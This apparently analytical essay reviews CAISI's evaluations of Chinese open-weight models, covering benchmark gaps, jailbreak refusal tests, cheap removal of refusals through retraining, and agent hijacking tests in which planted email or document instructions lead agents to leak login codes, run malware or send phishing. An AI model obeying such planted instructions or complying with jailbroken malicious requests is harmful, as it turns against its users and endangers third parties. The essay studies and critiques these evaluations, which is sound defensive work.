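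CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show a similar pattern. GPT-5 and Kimi were almost level on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (89.8% to 89.3%), and Kimi was slightly ahead on SMT (93.1% to 91.8%). On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 led by 73.5% to 40.0%. Kimi outscored the older Opus 4 on three science and mathematics tests but trailed it on all three tests of hacking and software. CAISI called Kimi a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The largest gain was on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. CAISI did not say how many months Kimi lagged behind.

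### Private tests and contaminated ones

Hartford complained in 2025 that outsiders could not reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. The complaint also applies to the V4 Pro report, but only to part of it. In May CAISI named two held-out benchmarks, which are kept private so that models cannot have seen them in training: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the questions. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has the largest gap in the table, 39 points, but in July it described that benchmark as public, so outsiders can inspect it.

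With enough computing power, an independent group could check seven of the nine results. It could not check PortBench, and CAISI has promised only to publish a detailed description of it at some point. A good description would let others build a similar test and see whether V4 Pro does as badly on it, even if CAISI never reveals its own tasks.

CAISI has a good reason to keep some tasks secret. Developers train models on internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. They can also train on exercises that closely resemble a well-known test. Either practice raises a model's score more than its ability. This would help explain why V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but falls far behind on PortBench, although the two benchmarks also test different kinds of programming.

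Ihle and colleagues tried to measure the effect using 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. They estimated from about 110 such measurements that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

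CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the low end of the range for private benchmarks, although most of the benchmarks CAISI used are public. The study supports CAISI's use of held-out tests, but it does not show that contamination causes the whole difference between the public and private results, because the two groups also contain different mixes of tasks. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests in the study are private.

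Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, but a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled. Closed models may also have an advantage, because testing them normally means sending the questions to a service outside the evaluator's control. Ihle and colleagues think this exposure may have inflated closed models' scores on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, while DeepSeek cannot see the questions that CAISI puts to its own copy of V4 Pro. Nobody has shown that a developer exploited this unequal exposure on PortBench.

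Secret tests would also be suspect if CAISI could pick the ones that made Chinese models look bad. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That answers the most serious form of the suspicion, though CAISI does not say when it made the commitment or where it recorded it. One chart in the report is still selective. It sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. The overall rating uses all nine benchmarks, so the omission does not affect it, but a reader who looks only at the chart will overestimate the disagreement between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's.

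### Whether a simple set-up holds the models back

For hacking and programming tasks, CAISI used a basic agent from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from UK AISI. The agent works in a loop in which the model chooses a step, runs a command and reads the result. It stops when it finishes or uses up its budget, which was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

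The weighting accounts for an agent rereading its own history at every step. Each token the agent writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts a further 2%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and reads 20 million in total, including repeats, uses 792,000 of its budget of one million.

Programmers rarely work this way. They use harnesses such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which manage a model's tools, files and memory, and AI developers train their models to work in these programs. Brand, who wrote most of the newsletter's comment on CAISI, argues that a simple loop with a fixed budget hides what current models can do. He writes that benchmarks run this way suggest AI cannot yet port software to another language, although it had already helped port Bun, a large programming tool, with a million changed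 lines. The example does not fit CAISI's results very well, because GPT-5.5 passed 78% of PortBench's hidden checks with the same simple agent. But he is probably right that the models could score higher than they did in CAISI's tests. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives the prompts, agent and token budget as likely reasons.

The simple set-up puts open-weight models at a disadvantage only if it lowers their scores more than those of closed models, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Prompting can matter, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores show, but better harnesses might help the American models even more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of tests.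 They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. If CAISI gave each model its best harness, it would measure something closer to what customers get, but it could no longer separate the model from the product.

CAISI took much the same precautions with V4 Pro as it later did with GLM-5.2. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That check would catch a faulty installation, but it reveals little about the agent tasks, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that need no tools or long sequences of steps. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results on an agent benchmark would have been a better answer to Brand.

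Brand and Lambert disagree about how much this matters. Brand believes the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real performance. Lambert also considers the benchmarks imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does. A month earlier, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) had warned against treating the gap as a single number. He assumes leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, since they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their success to this, because their models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. He finds them less robust in use, for instance with very long texts.

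### Epoch AI's index

CAISI's critics often cite a rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Lambert read it as showing a gap of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025.

The index also uses IRT, but it works with whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. When a model's capability increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML,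 a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. CAISI's simpler formula has no slope, so it assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply.

Yet CAISI and Epoch AI agree more closely on the gap in ability than on the gap in months. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 index points, which it describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the same two models that mark the start and end of CAISI's eight-month gap. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.6 on the index, a little above GPT-5 (150.0) and well below GPT-5.5 (158.2).

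Much of the difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the gap in months comes from how each counts. Suppose an open-weight model released in late April 2026 exactly matches GPT-5, and nothing clearly better than GPT-5 appeared until Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did, gives a gap of more than eight months. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. That day falls in mid-November, so the gap for the same model is about five months.

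Epoch AI's test for "significantly better" shortens the gap further. The test recalculates the index many times on resampled data and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average gap grew from four months to six. Epoch AI says its figure may also understate the true gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models. Critics who cite Epoch AI's four-month figure against CAISI's eight months should therefore include these qualifications.

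### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The two models were released about six months apart, though CAISI did not express the capability gap in months.

Cloutier and colleagues found the same gap. They averaged scores from four recent tests of agent work, including programming and web research, and ran most of the tests on their own set-up. Brand helped to choose the benchmarks and check the results. On this average, GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2 was released. This group was more sympathetic and used different tests, so its result is good evidence that CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was reasonable. Other measures give different gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis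 and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which is only 3.4 months older.

CAISI changed its tests between estimating an eight-month gap and a six-month gap, so the fall may not reflect rapid progress by open-weight models. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added ExploitBench, a public hacking test for which it has no V4 Pro score. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench, by 43.8% to 41.7%, which is well within the margin of error. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% against V4 Pro's imputed 32%.

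GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had similar results, but CAISI rated them level with American models released four months apart. GLM-5.2's better hacking score could explain some of that gap, and the new selection of tests could explain the rest. CAISI didn't say why it changed the tests, and it published the July ratings only as charts, though it had given numbers in May. If it published V4 Pro's rating on both sets of tests, readers could see how much of the apparent improvement came from the new selection.

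The July assessment gives another example of the difference between public and private tests. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, close to the 79% that the older Opus 4.6 had reached in May. On the private PortBench, it scored 42% against Opus 4.6's 60%. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but used the PortBench result to dispute Z.ai's comparison with Opus.

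The gap in one domain can differ from the overall gap. In hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, and UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI rated Kimi K3's hacking ability using only ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and this rating had a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

CAISI promised in its V4 Pro report to give a fuller account of its rating method "in the near future". An appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment added some details, such as the rule that a model counts as a leader only if it beats every earlier model from its country. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* covers a related topic but came out before the V4 Pro evaluation, so it is not the promised account. The most useful additions would be the weights, the numerical ratings and the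 task-by-task results on the public benchmarks, because an outside statistician could use them to recalculate the gap and see how it changes when any one test is left out.

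## Testing refusals when anyone can change the weights

In CAISI's 2025 study, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%. NIST described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. A refusal score is hard to interpret for a model with public weights, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

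### How CAISI scores refusals

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI explained that it wrote 30 single-message requests to test refusals on hacking, covering subjects such as planning attacks, writing malicious code and evading defences. Each request states a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI included the purpose because much hacking knowledge is dual-use, meaning that defenders need it too, so a request with no stated purpose might deserve an answer.

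The testers first gave each model the requests as written, then repeated them with 30 public jailbreaks. They reported each model's result for the most effective jailbreak, which an attacker would presumably also choose.

Other AI models grade the answers, and the main score is the share they grade as "fully compliant". A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something too vague to use, so a second score measures detail. CAISI has a list of relevant keywords for each question and calculates the percentage that appear in the answer.

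Neither score measures whether the answer is correct. CAISI says its biology questions test compliance and detail but not accuracy. A model that confidently gives useless instructions can therefore look as dangerous as one whose instructions work.

The test also used only 30 requests, so a single answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks also inflates the score. If every jailbreak worked 20% of the time and the results were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 36% on average by luck alone. CAISI avoided this problem in its agent hijacking tests by choosing the best attack on a separate set of cases, but it doesn't mention doing so for jailbreaks. Luck could distort a close comparison, but it could not produce a gap like the one between 94% and 8%.

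### Whether the weakness belongs to open models

Hartford argued that DeepSeek's weak refusals were typical of open models. The 2025 study offers a way to check this because it included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. NIST's announcement gives only a combined compliance rate for the American models, 8%. If that is a plain average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most about a third of the requests, and that many only if the other three refused everything.

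*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges instead of averages, with 5 to 12% for the American models and 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's. NIST's 94% falls just below the second range, so the two may come from different measures. But if the first range includes gpt-oss, then an American open-weight model resisted public jailbreaks about as well as the closed models did, and the 2025 result would be mainly a finding about DeepSeek.

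People who attacked gpt-oss more persistently had more success. Hartford says the larger version is very easy to jailbreak. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, eventually jailbroke the smaller version on every request they tried, using manual prompting and repeated attempts. These results are compatible with a low score in CAISI's test, since a model can resist well-known jailbreaks and still be jailbroken by a skilled person who keeps adapting.

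The networking company Cisco tested some of the models that Hartford said were missing from CAISI's study. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) covers eight open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral's Large-2, Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and the smaller gpt-oss model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Its researchers reported that the models were highly susceptible to manipulation, and that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks.

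Cisco's result supports Hartford's view that the problem extends well beyond China, although Cisco tested only open-weight models and so cannot show that closed ones do better. The result also suggests that CAISI's single-message requests underestimate what a patient user could get from a model.

### GLM-5.2's mixed results

By July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests even with the most effective public jailbreak and no filters around the model. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed. CAISI may have changed the requests and jailbreaks since 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable with R1-0528's 94%. Still, the result shows that a developer can publish a model's weights and train refusals that hold up fairly well against public jailbreaks.

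GLM-5.2 behaved differently when no one mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting similar work. In its own hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI was "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though V4 Pro occasionally refused.

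CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request is not overtly malicious. That description is fair, but it is less clear that the model should have refused, because a company checking whether attackers could exploit a flaw in its own software would give the model much the same task.

American models had also accepted such work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reported that gpt-oss never refused the study's hacking exercises and that OpenAI's closed o3 model refused 0.7% of the time. Those exercises were mostly competition puzzles, which are less dangerous than attacks on a real browser engine.

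The developer of a closed model can deal with dual-use work by checking who the customer is. Z.ai planned a similar check for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that the company would delay the public release by about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Z.ai can enforce that restriction only on its own service.

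GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

### Filters on one side of the comparison

In these refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. The filters included classifiers, which are programs that recognise requests about a particular dangerous subject. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 with nothing added, to match how they would run if someone hosted them privately.

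This difference probably matters most for the biology questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections around their new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Part of GLM-5.2's deficit in biology may therefore come from the other models' filters, which Z.ai could not have put into a downloadable file.

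CAISI could have measured how much Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refuse without their filters. It already had versions of both models with the filters switched off, which it used for the capability tests, and giving those versions the same harmful requests would have taken little extra work.

The 2025 comparison may have the same problem. Ticong writes that CAISI tested all the models on locally run weights, but this is unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI tested them through their developers' services, those services' filters may account for part of the two models' low score.

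Several configurations are possible, and each matches a different user:

| What the tester runs | Whose situation it matches | Used in the GLM-5.2 refusal tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with its filters on | An ordinary customer | Yes |
| Closed model with its filters off | A tester comparing trained refusals | No |
| Open-weight model as downloaded | A private host who adds no protection | Yes |
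| Open-weight model behind a guard model | A company that deploys it with care | No |
| Open-weight model with its refusals removed | Someone determined to misuse it | No |

Open-source developers can reasonably object to the fourth row because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added safeguards. Hartford recommends a guard model or similar protection, and OpenAI says that companies using gpt-oss may need to add safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its hosted products. A company that follows this advice with GLM-5.2 offers its customers a safer product than the model CAISI tested.

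Guard models are also available to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a policy the user supplies. CAISI could choose one guard, test every open-weight model with and without it, and publish both sets of scores. Buyers would then see how much an inexpensive precaution helps. But a strong guard would block most malicious requests whichever model it was paired with, so the scores with the guard would mainly measure the guard. A guard that blocked everything would also get a perfect score, so CAISI would have to count how many harmless requests the guard blocked.

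It is still unknown how much a guard would help GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not test the model with one and OpenAI's report evaluates the guard models themselves. Guards also have limits. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers got through several layers of safeguards by designing an attack for each layer.

Testing a model through its developer's own service would not necessarily produce a better score either. CAISI warned that results on Z.ai's and DeepSeek's services might differ from its own, especially for safeguards. But when the research group FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service, any protections DeepSeek had added did little to stop its attacks. *Security Stress Test*, the group's report, says that three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject tested, and that the model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry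 and programming.

### Why the score may also be too kind

CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. It did not test any model with its refusals removed.

Removing refusals can be cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which describes an analysis Anthropic had published a few days earlier, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Vonk often argues for running models on one's own machine.

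Simple techniques may avoid even that expense. In that analysis, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its comparison has the same imbalance as CAISI's if the Claude models had filters around them. But the GLM-5.3 result does not depend on the comparison, and Anthropic obtained it after Z.ai had delayed the release to strengthen the safeguards.

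Only one person has to pay the $1,200, because that person can upload the modified weights for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public, and Hartford's Dolphin is one example. Even if the original model scores well on refusals, those refusals are only a small obstacle to someone willing to look for such a version. The score matters more for casual users and for customers of a company that hosts the original model, since they cannot change the weights.

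Some closed models can be retrained too, because their developers let customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI report, found that the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were as easy to remove as those of DeepSeek R1. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can screen the training examples or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

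CAISI's score for a bare open-weight model therefore applies only to a person who downloads the model, changes nothing and types in requests. It overstates the risk when a company uses a guard, and it understates what an attacker can get.

### Testing the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by modifying the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous risk assessment of open weights should cover a reasonable range of such modifications. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments, criticised earlier open-weight releases for relying on refusal rates, which describe only the published version.

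OpenAI researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. First they retrained gpt-oss, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

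One of the biology tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. If OpenAI had only tested whether the published model refused, the model would have done very well, but OpenAI would not have learned what knowledge it contained.

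Other results were more reassuring. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests, in which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, and the company published the weights.

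This method addresses the misuse question much more directly than a refusal score, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The evaluation group METR reviewed the experiments and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review, and METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI told METR that it had set its internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

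Wallace and colleagues also list weaknesses in their study. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They did not retrain the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

Worst-case testing would treat open-weight developers more equally in one respect, because the result would not depend on how many known jailbreaks each had trained its model to resist. It would also give developers no credit for training careful refusals. Few small developers could afford to repeat OpenAI's study, but a government evaluator could do it for them, perhaps in a cheaper version that only removes the refusals and repeats the ability tests.

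The cheaper form would probably reveal more about models' abilities in biology than in hacking. AISI met few refusals in its hacking tests, and gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, so there was little hidden ability to uncover. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. Yet CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measures only whether the model complies and how detailed its answers are. Because the test does not measure accuracy, it cannot show whether the extra answers would help anyone do harm.

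### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

The dispute would matter less if developers could build protections that stay in place when someone retrains the model. One approach, "unlearning", trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge or resist harmful changes, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Another approach suppresses concepts such as violence in the model's internal workings, but someone with the skill to fine-tune the model can often undo that too.

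Filtering the training data looks more promising. If a developer leaves out material on a dangerous subject, the model never learns it, so removing the refusals does not bring it back. Bengio and colleagues say recent evidence shows that filtering is more robust than the other methods. It seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have found every harmful document.

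OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the data therefore made little difference, though this does not show the effect of removing nearly all of it.

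An attacker may also be able to put the missing knowledge back. Wallace and colleagues suggest that further training on the filtered-out documents could make a model more capable, but they did not try it. A model with a web browser can also look up some of what its developer left out.

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the technical protections for open-weight models as immature. The leading releases of 2026 give little sign that developers have solved the problem. In July, CAISI was still warning that people who host open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards, and GLM-5.3 came out with weak safeguards two months later. Filtering training data is also least suited to preventing hacking, the subject of most recent government tests. A model learns to attack software from largely the same material it needs to learn to write and repair programs, so removing that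 material would also make it a worse programmer.

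## Tests of risk to the model's own users

In a refusal test, the user is the attacker and other people are the possible victims. CAISI has also tested for risks to the user, such as an outsider hijacking the user's agent or the model repeating propaganda that the user takes for fact. Some critics also fear that Chinese models send data to China or contain hidden behaviour. The ease of retraining open weights matters less for these risks than for misuse, because people who want to write malware have a reason to remove a model's refusals, but nobody has a reason to make their own assistant easier to hijack.

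### How an agent hijacking test works

A language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as a single stream of text, so a sentence in an email can have the same effect as an order from the user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, describes tests of this weakness with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the university ETH Zurich. A typical scenario runs as follows:

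1. The evaluator builds a simulated workspace with invented emails, files and calendar entries, and gives the agent tools for handling them.
2. The agent receives a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages.
3. One of the items it reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send a login code to a stranger.
4. The evaluator checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The share of scenarios in which it did so is the attack success rate.

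CAISI added more damaging instructions to the framework. The new instructions were for the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

The success rate depends heavily on how the attacker words the instruction. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some user tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. A low score against well-known attacks may therefore mean only that the developer has defended against those attacks.

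Attacks also succeeded more often when CAISI repeated them. Across five planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the attacks must have worked much less often on some tasks than on others. The tasks also differ in how much harm they do. One sends a harmless email to a stranger, while another steals the user's files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at the result for each task as well as the average.

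### Hijacking results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

According to NIST, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 study, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials.

The rates that journalists took from the full report suggest that this difference was large in absolute terms, not only as a ratio. Ticong writes that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced them in none.

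Hartford does not adequately answer this finding. His list of NIST's findings covers jailbreaks, political content, performance and cost, but omits hijacking. Elsewhere he says that the models might respond to malicious prompts "in simulated environments". The test harmed no one because it was simulated, but an agent with access to a real mailbox would have sent the emails.

His complaint about missing open models is more relevant here. NIST compared R1-0528 with "U.S. frontier models" on hijacking but with "U.S. reference models" on jailbreaks, so the hijacking comparison may have left out gpt-oss, the study's only American open-weight model. If it did, the 12-fold difference may not be specific to DeepSeek.

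American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. This is a good reason for governments to publish comparisons, since buyers cannot tell from a model's mathematics or programming scores how well it resists hijacking.

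In the contest, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who used a single fixed set of attacks could therefore unfairly make some models look more robust than they are. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI reduced this problem by testing each model with the attacks that worked best against it.

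That assessment used HijackEval, a private benchmark that CAISI built, in which agents handle synthetic email, calendar and document data. CAISI first tried 31 public attacks. It combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document) and chose the best attack for each combination and each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that writes an attack, tests it and keeps searching for a stronger one. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. In the 2025 Claude test, tailored attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, which suggests that the automated search better shows what a determined attacker could do. But the search was also a narrower test, because CAISI ran it on only one malicious task and one place to hide the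 attack, with five independent runs.

As in the refusal tests, CAISI left the American developers' filters on and added none to the open-weight models, so the result does not show how well GLM-5.2 would do if its host screened incoming emails and documents for planted instructions. CAISI also concludes that GLM-5.2 is probably more robust than "other open weight models", but the others it tested were all Chinese, so the comparison does not cover gpt-oss or Llama.

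Even with these limits, the hijacking tests are fairer to open-weight developers than the refusal tests. They measure something users want, and a Chinese model can do well on them, as GLM-5.2 did.

### Scoring political content

For the 2025 study, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. NIST said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models.

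CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If an answer repeated one of a question's four talking points, the score for that question would be 25%. A refusal repeats no talking points, so a model could presumably lower its score by declining to answer. CAISI labels the results "censorship", but the score as defined is a better measure of what a model repeats than of what it leaves out.

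The fourfold difference of 2025 is a ratio between small percentages. Ticong reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Its English rate was about twice that of the American models, and its Chinese rate was at least four times theirs.

Kimi K2 Thinking showed an even larger difference between languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. They agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, publishing the results by language improved on the single ratio in NIST's first announcement, because a company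 can look up the results for the languages its customers use.

Outside research confirms that the language of the question matters and that the pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused to answer or gave slanted answers in Chinese. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-Z1, gave accurate and detailed answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese.

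Refusals, which CAISI's score may miss, can be common even in recent models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied 96% of the time on harmless political topics and 18% of the time on these claims, the largest drop of any model. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models.

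Hartford does not deny the slant, but he attributes it to Chinese data and law and does not count it as a security vulnerability. His explanation is plausible, since China's rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values". But a company that builds a history tutor or a news summary on the model needs to know about false statements whatever their cause. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that financial firms worry inherited censorship could distort a model's account of risk in the Chinese property market.

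Hartford's stronger objection is that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. CAISI gave the American models its questions, but questions built around CCP talking points can reveal only one kind of slant. American models have slants too. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to score policies endorsed by different governments and justify their scores. GPT-5 gave an average of 82.2 to policies endorsed by the United States and 70.2 to those endorsed by China. Claude Sonnet's averages were 72.0 and 53.9, and Gemini's were 85.0 and 69.2.

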